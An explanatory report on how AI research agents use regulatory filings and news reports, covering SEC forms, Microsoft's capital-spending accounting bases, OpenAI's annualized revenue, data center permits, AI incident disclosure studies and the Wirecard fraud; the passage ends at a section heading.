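# News reports and regulatory filings as sources for AI research agents: what each omits, how the choice affects accuracy, and how benchmarks check it

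## How does a fact reach an AI research agent, and what are filings and news reports?

An AI research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web, opening pages and composing a reply over many steps. People use such agents to look up facts about companies, such as last quarter's revenue or the number of generators at a data center. Many of these facts appear in both regulatory filings and news reports. A regulatory filing is a document that a company or person must submit to a public authority. A news report is a journalistic account by someone other than the party that disclosed the facts. The two often differ in detail because reporters round figures, leave out some details and add others, while filings must follow rules about what to include and how to compute it. An agent's answer can therefore depend on which one it opens.

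### The agent loop

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. Searching sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract or summary of the page). Fetching returns the content of the page at one address. The agent goes back and forth between searching and fetching until it stops, then outputs an answer and the evidence it has collected.

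Commercial tools extend this pattern only slightly. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool lists actions for opening a page and finding text within it. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model first determines whether to search. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several companies can take ten or more. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientific work, describes research agents as converging on one cycle: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. Larger systems divide the work among agents. In the design in *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), a lead agent assigns parts of the question to sub-agents, and a separate review agent checks at the end that every claim has a source. The review agent works from what the sub-agents passed up, so it may not see a caveat that one of them dropped.

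A search result says little about where a number came from. Anthropic's search results give an address, a title and the date the site was last updated, which may differ from the date of the figure. No field marks a page as an original filing or a copy of one, so an agent that answers from the snippet alone can judge the source only by its address and title. Yu and colleagues call answering this way "surface-level skimming". On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, they counted it in 20 of 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini and 17 of 100 with MiroThinker-30B. These counts are good evidence that the failure happens, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens now, because another language model assigned the labels and both agents ran on small models that are no longer current.

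An agent that finds a page may still fail to read some or all of it. In the same BrowseComp runs, anti-scraping defenses stopped MiroThinker-30B at 392 of 4,666 steps, about 8%. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* retrieves a page's full text and extracts text from PDFs, but it does not support pages that a browser has to build with JavaScript. The SEC's interactive viewer for company filings needs JavaScript, but the plain document behind it does not. Length can also be a problem, because an annual report can run to hundreds of pages and OpenAI's tool by default caps how much web content a search run can return.

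Citations in an answer from OpenAI's tool show only the most relevant references. Developers can request a separate, often longer list of every source the model consulted, which may include third-party finance feeds as well as web pages. Anthropic's citations include an extract of the cited text, so a reader can compare it with the claim. Neither company's citations show whether the cited page was repeating another source.

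### Company filings

In the United States, public companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC decides which topics a filing must cover and how the company should present them, but the company writes it. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the agency "does not vouch for the accuracy" of filings. Its staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. Readers who trust a filing are therefore relying mostly on the legal penalties for false statements and on the company's auditor.

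Form 10-K, the annual report, describes the company's business, main risks and significant lawsuits, and includes management's explanation of the year's results. Item 8 contains the financial statements and notes that explain them. An independent accountant audits these statements and gives an opinion. Most opinions are "unqualified", meaning that the statements fairly present the company's position under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the US accounting rules. The audit does not cover everything in the 10-K, so a customer count in the business description or a profit measure that departs from GAAP may be unaudited. SEC rules require a company that uses a non-GAAP measure to show how it differs from the closest GAAP figure.

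Form 10-Q, the quarterly report, is shorter than the 10-K, and the SEC describes its financial statements as unaudited. Companies file it only for the first three quarters of their fiscal year, so an agent that needs a fourth-quarter figure must usually take it from the company's earnings announcement or subtract the nine-month total from the annual total.

That schedule may change. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their 10-Qs with a half-yearly Form 10-S, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). It was still a proposal on November 24, when accounting professors criticized it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that companies that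 chose this option could still publish first- and third-quarter numbers in earnings releases. Those releases might then be the fullest accounts available for those quarters.

Form 8-K, the current report, covers events that companies must report before their next periodic report, such as a large acquisition, a bankruptcy, or the departure of a chief executive. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* gives the usual deadline as four business days after the event. Many companies also use the form to announce their results, attaching the press release as an exhibit. The release typically summarizes financial statements that will appear in full later, in the 10-Q or 10-K. Item 4.02 is especially important for checking numbers, because a company must use it when it concludes that financial statements it has already issued contain an error and that investors should no longer rely on them. The corrected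 statements may follow much later.

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, typically on Form S-1, as an SEC bulletin on initial public offerings explains. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which goes to investors. According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), the prospectus must include audited financial statements and a description of the business, its risks and its management. A second part contains exhibits and other information that the company must file but need not deliver to investors. For a company that has been private, the S-1 is often the first public document with audited accounts, so any revenue figures published earlier came from other sources.

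The SEC publishes all of this on EDGAR, its free online database, both as documents for people to read and as tagged data. Companies label the numbers in their financial statements in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), so that a program can find, say, net income for a given period without parsing the page. The SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes a service that supplies these data and each company's filing history, updated throughout the day, with no key or login required. When the SEC launched the service, it said that it was meant for developers and third-party services. Tags avoid errors in parsing the page, but a program can still miss the right tag. Revenue, for instance, can be under a general revenue tag or a narrower one for revenue from contracts with customers, and a program that looks for only one of them may find nothing,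 or an old number.

Companies also file documents unrelated to their accounts. A developer that wants to run backup generators at a data center usually applies to a state or local agency for an air permit, and the application typically lists the generators with their capacity and expected emissions. These documents are scattered across many agencies' websites, often as scanned PDFs. No auditor checks them, and they have no tags like EDGAR's.

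### From the company's books to the agent's answer

A hypothetical software company sells partly through resellers. In one quarter, its customers pay $2,410 million, of which the resellers keep $273 million. The company counts only what it receives, so it records revenue of $2,137 million. This rule for computing the figure is its accounting basis, which the company describes in a note to its financial statements.

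The press release comes next, usually before the 10-Q. It gives revenue as "$2.14 billion" and includes condensed tables but few of the notes, so it probably omits the rule about resellers. The company may also lead with a non-GAAP profit measure and put the reconciliation in a table near the end. Even if the release is accurate, it can give a reader a different idea of the quarter than the full statements would.

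A wire service, which supplies stories to many news outlets, then reports "revenue of $2.1 billion". The figure has lost two digits and any remaining sign of how the company computed it. If an executive tells another reporter that customers spent $2.4 billion on the company's products, both published numbers are accurate, and a headline may call either one "sales". Many filed facts never reach the news. The Journalist's Resource, a website that helps reporters with research, notes that companies and others file millions of documents with the SEC every year, that nobody can read them all, and that few contain news.

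An aggregator, a site that republishes or compiles figures from other sources, may draw on the press release, the news story or the tagged data. O'Reilly's *How to Read Financial Statements*, an appendix to an older investing handbook, describes data services that reformat EDGAR data for financial websites and typically show the five most recent quarters. Such a site might copy the invented company's $2,137 million correctly but mislead readers by listing it as "Total revenue" beside competitors that count reseller sales in full.

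The agent handles the figure last, and may see it in a snippet without the column heading that gave its period or unit. It may also find several versions and fail to reconcile them. Yu and colleagues found that 10 of 100 reports from one research system and 23 of 100 from another overlooked a conflict between sources or relied too heavily on one source. An agent's own notes can also omit whether a statement is provisional. *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) describes an investment team that used AI agents to analyze filings from about twenty companies. One agent wrote two sentences as a working thought, they ended up in a record of the team's rules without being marked as provisional, and later agents treated them as authoritative. This is one team's experience over a single quarter, but agents could mistake a preliminary revenue figure for a final one in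 the same way.

Real paths are less orderly than this. An agent can go straight to EDGAR, and an aggregator can skip the news story. If the company later announces under Item 4.02 that the quarter's statements were wrong, the old release and stories stay online, and an agent can still find them without seeing the correction. Five pages that agree on $2.1 billion don't amount to five confirmations, since they may all be based on the same release.

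### What "source quality" mixes together

Researchers call the document that first records a fact its primary source, and a document that repeats the fact a secondary source. The same document can be primary for one fact and secondary for another. A 10-K is the primary source for a company's audited revenue, but a secondary source for a market-size estimate the company took from a consulting firm. A news story is secondary when it summarizes an earnings release and primary when it reports what a reporter learned in an interview. On a strict reading, the press release is the primary source for a quarter's headline revenue, even though the 10-Q, which appears later, is the better document.

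That last case isn't awkward, because a primary source doesn't have to be the best source. Advice to prefer high-quality sources conflates three properties that don't always occur together: how close a document is to the original disclosure, how likely its contents are to be correct, and whether it answers the question.

Sources closer to the original disclosure are usually more reliable, because every copy is a chance for error. But if a company later says its 10-K was wrong, a news story about the correction is more accurate than the 10-K, even though the 10-K is the original disclosure. An aggregator that copies tagged data by machine may also reproduce a figure more faithfully than a reporter who read the filing.

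Fitness for the question is the easiest of these to overlook, because an official document seems conclusive. A company must disclose a chief financial officer's departure on Form 8-K, but the SEC's summary of the rule mentions no duty to give a reason, so a filing that is first-hand and almost certainly correct may still not explain why the officer left. If the question is how much customers of the invented software company spent in total, the right answer is in the executive's looser remark to a reporter, not in the $2,137 million of revenue reported in the company's 10-Q. A grade by document type, such as the provenance levels that a benchmark may record for its sources, cannot detect this problem, because a document's fitness depends on the question.

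## What detail does a news report leave out of a filing?

Whether a figure fits a question often depends on details that a reporter has left out. For example, when Microsoft announced its results for July to September 2026 on October 28, investors were watching its capital expenditure, which is its spending on long-lasting assets, now mostly data centers and the chips inside them. Herrera's Fortune story, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026), put the quarter's capital expenditures at $45.2 billion. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) report *美股業績丨微軟季績勝預期 Azure雲業務增長48%* put them at $39.37 billion, or $45.2 billion including leases. Both stories are right, but someone who reads only Herrera's can't tell that "capital expenditures" may or may not include leases.

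### Microsoft's capital spending

The smaller amount is the kind that appears in the cash-flow statement, which tracks money coming into and going out of a company. Microsoft's line for it is "Additions to property and equipment", and a purchase counts there when Microsoft pays for it. The larger amount counts equipment when Microsoft receives it and also includes finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases on credit. The company puts the leased building or equipment on its balance sheet, along with a matching debt that it pays off over several years. Because little cash changes hands at the start, the new asset barely affects the cash-flow line. Companies disclose it in their lease notes instead.

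AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a research vendor's summary of the earnings call, gives the total, the cash paid and the finance leases. Subtracting the leases from the total gives a fourth amount.

| Amount, July–September 2026 | What it counts | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $45.2 billion | Purchases received, plus finance leases | How much did Microsoft add to its data centers and other assets? |
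| $39.4 billion | Cash paid for property and equipment, whenever it arrived | How much cash did the expansion use? |
| $37.8 billion | Purchases received, without finance leases | How much did Microsoft add by buying? |
| $7.4 billion | Finance leases alone | How much did it add by leasing? |

The cash and the leases add up to $46.8 billion, $1.6 billion more than the total. Payment timing probably explains the difference. Microsoft seems to have paid for more equipment during the quarter than it received, presumably because some bills were for earlier deliveries. Subtracting the cash from the total would therefore give $5.8 billion for the leases instead of $7.4 billion.

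Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus the cash amount of its capital spending. Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion, and subtracting the cash amount of $39.4 billion leaves the $18.6 billion that AlphaSense gives. Subtracting Herrera's $45.2 billion instead would leave $12.8 billion, about a third too low.

The choice affects growth figures even more. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a publication that follows the company, put capital expenditures for the same quarter of 2025 at $34.9 billion, including finance leases. Cash spending for that quarter, July to September, was $19,394 million. That is the $49,270 million that Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2* lists for the six months to December 2025, minus the $29,876 million it lists for the last three. Total capital spending therefore grew 30% in a year, while cash spending grew 103%.

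Chinese readers could find either growth rate in the news. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the financial news service Cailian Press, reported the 30% rise. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), from the investor site Gelonghui, reported that cash capital spending had more than doubled. According to 财联社, Microsoft said the rates differed because payments don't coincide with deliveries and finance leases made up a smaller share of the total. The 30% figure is better for judging how fast Microsoft is adding assets, and the 103% figure for judging the strain on its cash.

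Both growth rates leave out what Microsoft bought. About three-quarters of the 2026 total went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from about half the year before. On those rough shares, spending on short-lived assets rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Readers of a story that reports only the 30% rise could think Microsoft had stepped up construction. Higher memory and storage prices account for part of the increase, so the rise to $34 billion overstates the growth in computing capacity.

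Forecasts can also include or exclude leases. 信報 reported that analysts had expected $45.93 billion without leases and $51.81 billion with them, so Microsoft came in 14% below the first forecast and 13% below the second. A reader who took the cash result from one story and the forecast with leases from another would find a shortfall of 24%. Comparing the result with leases to the forecast without them would give a shortfall of less than 2%. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, compared the $45.2 billion with Microsoft's own forecast of more than $50 billion.

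Neither the cash amount nor the $45.2 billion total includes new operating leases, under which a company rents an asset without taking on most of the benefits and risks of owning it. Microsoft's quarterly report for January to March 2026 lists $24.4 billion of operating-lease assets separately from its $283.2 billion of property and equipment.

Capital spending figures also leave out leases that a company has signed but that have not yet begun. A lease goes onto the balance sheet only when the owner makes the building or equipment available, which for a data center can be years after signing. The amount in the headline of The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) is nearly three times the total capital spending for July to September. Anyone who adds signed leases to capital spending risks counting the same building twice, once at signing and again at delivery.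 Readers can check for this in the lease notes in a company's accounts, which separate finance leases from operating leases and describe significant leases that have yet to start.

Outlets differed in how much of this they reported. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), a wire story, covers Xbox revenue and share repurchases but gives no figure for capital spending. The summary and business highlights at the top of Microsoft's press release, which Xinhua's story follows closely, don't give one either. Fortune posted Herrera's story at 4:38 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the announcement. 格隆汇 published its story the next morning in Beijing, after the earnings call, and gave both amounts. These stories show that some news reports include the accounting basis, so an agent that finds one unexplained figure may be able to resolve it by opening a second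 story. A handful of stories about one company can't show how often reporters leave the basis out.

### Other common omissions

Companies report results separately for each main part of the business, called a segment. News reports tend to give each segment's revenue but leave out its costs. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, which covers July to September 2025, lists revenue, cost of revenue, operating expenses and operating income for each of the three segments the company had then. The Intelligent Cloud segment made $13.4 billion of operating income on revenue of $30.9 billion, a margin of 43%. The segment that included Office made $20.4 billion on revenue of $33.0 billion, a margin of 62%. Xinhua's story on the 2026 quarter gives the revenue of both current segments, Agents and Infra ($76.8 billion) and Devices and Consumer ($15.48 billion), but not their profits.

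A full breakdown also helps readers catch mistakes. AlphaSense gives an operating margin of 53% for "Microsoft Cloud", a group of products with revenue of $63.9 billion, but that margin almost certainly belongs to the whole Agents and Infra segment. Readers can check this only if they have the figures for both segments. Microsoft's total operating income was $45.9 billion, and Devices and Consumer, with a 35% margin, contributed about $5.4 billion. The remaining $40.5 billion is 53% of Agents and Infra's revenue, but would be 63% of Microsoft Cloud's.

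A story may also leave out the accounting basis of a profit figure. Herrera put Microsoft's profit at $36.6 billion, which is net income under GAAP, up 32% from a year earlier. Microsoft's press release, *FY27 Q1*, also gives a non-GAAP figure of $36.4 billion, up only 18%, which excludes the effect of its investments in OpenAI. The growth rates differ so much because those investments lost Microsoft $3.086 billion in the 2025 quarter and gained it $207 million in the 2026 quarter. The 18% figure better answers a question about how the underlying business is doing.

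财联社 reported Microsoft's $207 million gain as a loss. The press release prints the adjustment as "$(207)", with parentheses marking a negative number, because Microsoft subtracts the gain to reach the non-GAAP figure. The reporter probably took the negative number for a loss. Xinhua and 格隆汇 both reported the gain correctly.

News reports can also leave out dates. Herrera's story refers to "first-quarter revenue" without naming the months. Microsoft's fiscal first quarter runs from July to September, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean January to March. Microsoft spent $30.9 billion in cash on property and equipment from January to March, compared with $39.4 billion from July to September. The original document can also be misread. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3* prints the $30,876 million for January to March in the same row as $80,146 million for the nine months to March,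 so a program that reads the wrong column will be off by a factor of 2.6.

The forecast for annual spending is ambiguous in the same way. Herrera wrote that Microsoft expected capital expenditures of roughly $175 billion in calendar 2026. 财联社 gave the same amount for "this year" in a story about the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which could mean either the calendar year or the fiscal year ending in June 2027. Both stories were also out of date, because Microsoft put the calendar-year figure at about $170 billion on its earnings call.

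Companies sometimes change figures they have already published, either restating them to correct an error or recasting them after a reorganization so that periods are comparable. After eleven years with three segments, Microsoft switched to two in the 2026 quarter. It reported a 3% fall in Devices and Consumer revenue to $15.48 billion, which implies about $16.0 billion a year earlier. No story from October 2025 contains that number, because the nearest segment at the time was More Personal Computing, with revenue of $13.76 billion. A reader who treated the two segments as the same would calculate growth of about 13% instead of a 3% decline. The old stories are still accurate, but nothing in them shows that the categories later changed.

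Some figures come with conditions that a short news story has no room for. Xinhua reported that Microsoft's commercial remaining performance obligation, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet counted as revenue, had risen 73% to $677 billion. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft expects to count only about 30% of that, or roughly $200 billion, as revenue over the next twelve months. That portion grew 29%, so the 73% increase is a poor guide to how fast revenue will grow next year.

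Reporters sometimes keep the conditions. Herrera wrote that Anthropic had committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses them. The dates let a reader work out that the minimum averages a little under $7 billion a year, when the total alone could look like a single year's purchase.

Rounding seldom matters for a total. The revenue figures from Xinhua ($92.28 billion) and Herrera ($92.3 billion) differ by about 0.02%. Rounding can matter a lot when a reader subtracts one rounded figure from another. The $1.6 billion gap between Microsoft's capital-spending figures comes from three numbers rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion, so the true gap could be from about $1.45 billion to $1.75 billion. Filings usually give large companies' figures in millions, which makes the error negligible.

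### OpenAI's annualized revenue

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Annualized revenue is revenue from a short recent period, often a month, projected over a full year. Axios reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the $70 billion included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Without the adjustment, the figure was about $50 billion.

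A company's reported revenue depends on how it treats a partner's share of a sale. The invented software company, which sells through resellers, counted only the $2,137 million it received, which accountants call the net approach. Under the gross approach, it would record the full $2,410 million that customers paid and list the resellers' share as an expense. This would raise its revenue by 13% without changing its profit.

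Under US accounting rules (GAAP), a company records the full sale if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its own share if it arranges for someone else to provide the service. Accountants consider factors such as who is responsible for delivering the service and who sets the price. Two companies that sell through similar partners can therefore properly report revenue differently if their contracts differ. Annualized revenue is not a GAAP measure, so a company or its investors have more freedom to choose what to count when they give a reporter a figure.

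The $70 billion figure is closer than $50 billion to what customers spend on OpenAI's models, and it may be the fairer one to compare with Anthropic's revenue if Anthropic also counts partner sales in full. But it is the wrong answer to a question about how much revenue OpenAI itself records. The September stories left out how partner sales were counted, so a reader who later saw $50 billion could have concluded that OpenAI had lost more than a quarter of its business in a month.

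Anthropic's revenue is easier to check because the company released the prospectus for its public offering in October 2026. The notes to its audited financial statements must explain how it recognizes revenue, including any significant arrangements in which it acts only as an agent for another seller. Readers can check Axios's description of Anthropic's method against those notes. They still can't compare the audited revenue directly with OpenAI's annualized $50 billion, even if both companies account for partners in the same way. The audited statements cover past periods, whereas an annualized figure assumes that the latest month's sales will continue for a year. For a company that is growing quickly, the annualized figure will usually be much higher.

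### A data center's capacity

News stories also leave out detail from filings outside company accounts. They often give a data center's electrical power as a single figure in megawatts (MW) and omit the individual generators listed in its air permit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) describes the research group's database of major AI data centers, compiled from satellite imagery, permits and other public documents. A permit shows what an operator may install, while a satellite image can show what it has built so far.

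Suppose a news story describes a new site as a "200-megawatt data center", and the site's air permit covers 48 diesel generators of 3 MW each and two of 0.8 MW each for the offices, a total of 145.6 MW. The two numbers could both be right if the developer plans 200 MW for the whole campus and the permit covers only the first two buildings. The developer would then need another permit, or an amendment to this one, before installing generators for the rest.

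The generators' combined capacity is also higher than the power the buildings use, because operators install spares so that a breakdown during a power cut doesn't shut off the computers. If the 48 large generators stand in groups of six, and each group needs only five to carry its load, the site can rely on 40 of them, or 120 MW. Some of that power runs cooling and other equipment, so if the computers receive 80% of it, they have 96 MW, less than half of the number in the headline. Of these figures, 96 MW is the most useful for estimating how many chips the site could run, but a reader can't calculate it from the permit's list of generators without knowing how the operator arranges its spares and how much power the cooling and other equipment use. Those details may be in an engineering report attached to the application, or they may not be public.

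The permit contains details that the headline number omits. It may limit each backup generator to, say, 100 hours of operation a year, often because a site that could emit more would face stricter rules. A reader who saw only "145.6 MW of diesel generators" might think the data center had its own power plant, when under this limit the generators could run for little more than 1% of the year. A permit for gas turbines that supply a site's everyday power would allow them to run most of the time. The list of individual generators also lets a researcher compare the permit with a satellite image. If the image shows 24 large generators, the operator has installed half of what this permit allows, and a story that describes the site as a working 200-megawatt data center is premature.

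## What does a filing leave out that a news report may contain?

Filings also omit facts that appear in the news. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for 307 publicly documented AI incidents, such as self-driving crashes and chatbot errors, in the SEC filings of the companies involved. They could identify only four in filings from the following twelve months, so an agent that relied on filings alone would have missed almost all of them.

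### AI incidents in SEC filings

Chincholikar and Chawla took the 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media coverage. Where they could, they linked the developer or operator of each system to a US-listed company, tracing subsidiaries to their parents. They excluded private companies, foreign-listed companies and organizations they couldn't identify with confidence. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of them.

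For each incident, they searched the company's 8-Ks, 10-Qs and 10-Ks for the system or event, the technology and the type of harm. They also read the risk and legal sections of the next annual report, even when the search had found nothing there. They then classified each incident by the closest match.

| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
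| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language could easily mislead an agent, because a search would find a passage that looks relevant but doesn't mention the event. In 194 of the 278 cases, the passage matched the technology or the type of harm but not both. For example, if a chatbot had given someone dangerous medical advice, a warning that chatbots might infringe copyright would have matched the technology but not the harm. An agent that found only a warning about what might happen could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

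Most of the incidents that appeared in filings had cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million when it closed its business of buying and selling homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in filings, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

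The low count held up well when Chincholikar and Chawla checked it. They read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that their searches had missed, although with a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. When they varied the search window from six months to two years, the undisclosed share stayed between 97.7% and 99.0%. The legal-consequences category was less reliable, because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications. A later review moved one of the three into the top row, which would raise that row's count from four incidents to five.

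Every incident in the study came from a database built from media coverage, so the comparison could only find omissions from filings. It doesn't show that news reports are generally more complete. If 307 line items were picked from annual reports, most would probably be missing from newspapers. Chincholikar and Chawla rated 215 of the incidents as causing only limited harm, and they stress that an incident's absence from filings doesn't mean a company broke the law. They didn't search earnings calls, company blogs or unfiled press releases, where some of the incidents may have appeared.

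A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rate. It matched 1,901 incidents to companies' SEC filings, and the companies themselves had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. The two studies aren't independent, since both used the AI Incident Database, but the larger one added two other databases and included foreign companies that file with the SEC.

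### Why filings have gaps

A filing may leave out harm to people other than investors, mainly because US companies have to disclose a risk only if it is material. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Harm to other people meets this test only if it could also affect the company's finances or otherwise matter to investors.

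Allmendinger and colleagues give two examples from November 2024. Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings described the first type of risk but not the second. Across all 1,901 incidents, filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. These percentages overstate how much filings reveal, because a general warning counted as coverage.

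Whether a loss is material also depends on the company's size. A loss of $100 million would be about 0.2% of Microsoft's operating income for July to September 2026, but could ruin a small company. When a loss is uncertain, companies consider both its size and its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $1 billion might count about as much as a certain loss of $100 million. Even a small sum can be material if, for example, it reveals fraud by managers.

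A filing may also leave out recent events that a news report covers. Companies must report some events on Form 8-K within days, and since 2023 these have included material cyberattacks. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI incidents. Without one, a reporter can publish a story about an AI incident the same day, while the company can usually wait until its next quarterly or annual report to describe it, if it has to describe it at all. If a large company's fiscal year matches the calendar year, a January incident might first appear in a 10-Q in May. Under the SEC's proposal for optional half-yearly reports, it might not appear until August. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that three professional bodies for investment advisers, financial planners and analysts have warned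 that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps.

Companies also choose how to describe their risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But companies seldom change the warnings in response to events. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 845 incidents for which the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after. In 45% of these cases the company left the wording unchanged, and in another 44% its changes added nothing about that type of risk.

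A warning in a filing can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of user data this way. Most general warnings are not misleading in this way, but a reader can't tell from the word "may" in a risk section whether the event has already occurred.

When a company files an important contract as an exhibit, SEC rules let it redact terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential, which often include prices. The company must mark each redaction, so readers can see that something is missing. A reporter may learn the price from a leaked copy or from court records. Developers often apply for permits through a subsidiary set up for one project, so the application for a data center's generators may not name the technology company that will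 use the building. Local reporters may learn the company's name from officials or contractors.

Many companies file nothing with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company that files there, though many of these involved no identifiable company at all. The study linked OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish accounts, which is why the conflicting figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue reached the public through reporters. Some other countries require more. British private companies must file accounts with a public registry, although small ones can leave out much of the detail.

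### Hidden and absent details

Some details that seem to be missing from a filing are in a note or an exhibit, or have to be calculated, as with fourth-quarter revenue. Searching the company's filings further can help with these, but not with a figure the company never disclosed.

Filings often leave out a product's profit margin, though they may give its revenue. US accounting rules require companies to report profit for each major segment, and they define segments by how the company's top decision-maker reviews the business. A segment generally needs its own figures if it accounts for at least 10% of revenue, profit or assets. Companies must also break down revenue, but not profit, by groups of similar products.

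Suppose the invented software company from earlier has a single segment, with quarterly revenue of $2,137 million and operating profit of $600 million. It reports $800 million of revenue from database software and $1,337 million from security software. If the database business has a margin of 10%, it earns $80 million, and security earns the other $520 million, a margin of 39%. If the database margin is 40%, security earns $280 million, a margin of 21%. Both splits fit the filing, and so do many others. Only the total profit is public, so a reader can't calculate the margin of either business.

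An agent can quickly check whether a filing should contain a product's profit margin by reading the note that lists the company's segments. If the product isn't a segment and the company hasn't chosen to disclose its profit, the agent can stop searching the filings. It might still find the margin in a news report, if an executive mentioned it in an interview or a lawsuit made an internal document public. Otherwise the correct answer is that the figure isn't available, and a benchmark should give credit for that answer. An easy mistake is to report the margin of the whole segment instead, as AlphaSense apparently did for Microsoft Cloud.

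### Wirecard

A filing can also contain a false number. Wirecard, a payments company, was one of the 30 companies in Germany's main stock index. Its published accounts showed large profits and cash balances, and the accounting firm EY approved them year after year.

Financial Times reporter Dan McCrum began investigating Wirecard after a tip in 2015, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How the Financial Times Exposed a Billion-Dollar Fraud*. The tip came from a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls. McCrum checked such claims against official company registries. He also looked up old versions of the websites of companies Wirecard had bought, and found that one supposed payments company had recently been a tourism site. His stories attracted whistleblowers, who gave him internal documents. His colleague Stefania Palma visited the Manila office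 of an important Wirecard partner and found that it shared the space with a tour bus company and that nobody there seemed to process payments.

In January 2019, the Financial Times reported that Wirecard had used "forged and backdated contracts", according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication. Dan McCrum, a reporter at the newspaper, says Wirecard responded to the whistleblowers' evidence by saying that the sums were small and "not material". In October 2019, the newspaper published documents showing that half of the company's claimed business didn't exist, and Wirecard said the documents were fake.

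Official confirmation took another eight months. On October 21, Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to examine the allegations, according to Interaksyon's *Timeline*. KPMG reported on April 28, 2020, that Wirecard hadn't supplied enough documents to answer all of them. On June 18, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed, according to a Reuters timeline. On June 22, Wirecard announced that the money, about a quarter of its balance sheet, was missing.

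For nearly 17 months, then, an agent could have found a more accurate description of Wirecard in a newspaper than in its audited accounts. The newspaper had exposed forged contracts and nonexistent business, but the €1.9 billion figure came first from the auditor and the company. Its reporters also found the fraud partly through official records.

The German authorities paid too little attention to news about Wirecard. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, criticized the panel that examined companies' accounts for overlooking signals in the international media. The panel didn't select Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 reports for examination. At BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, the team responsible for accounts was unaware of some relevant articles, even ones that had caused the share price to drop sharply.

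The Wirecard criminal case is still open. In September 2026, the judges rejected former chief executive Markus Braun's claim to be a victim of the fraud, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported. The verdict is planned for January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

### Reports that rely on unnamed sources

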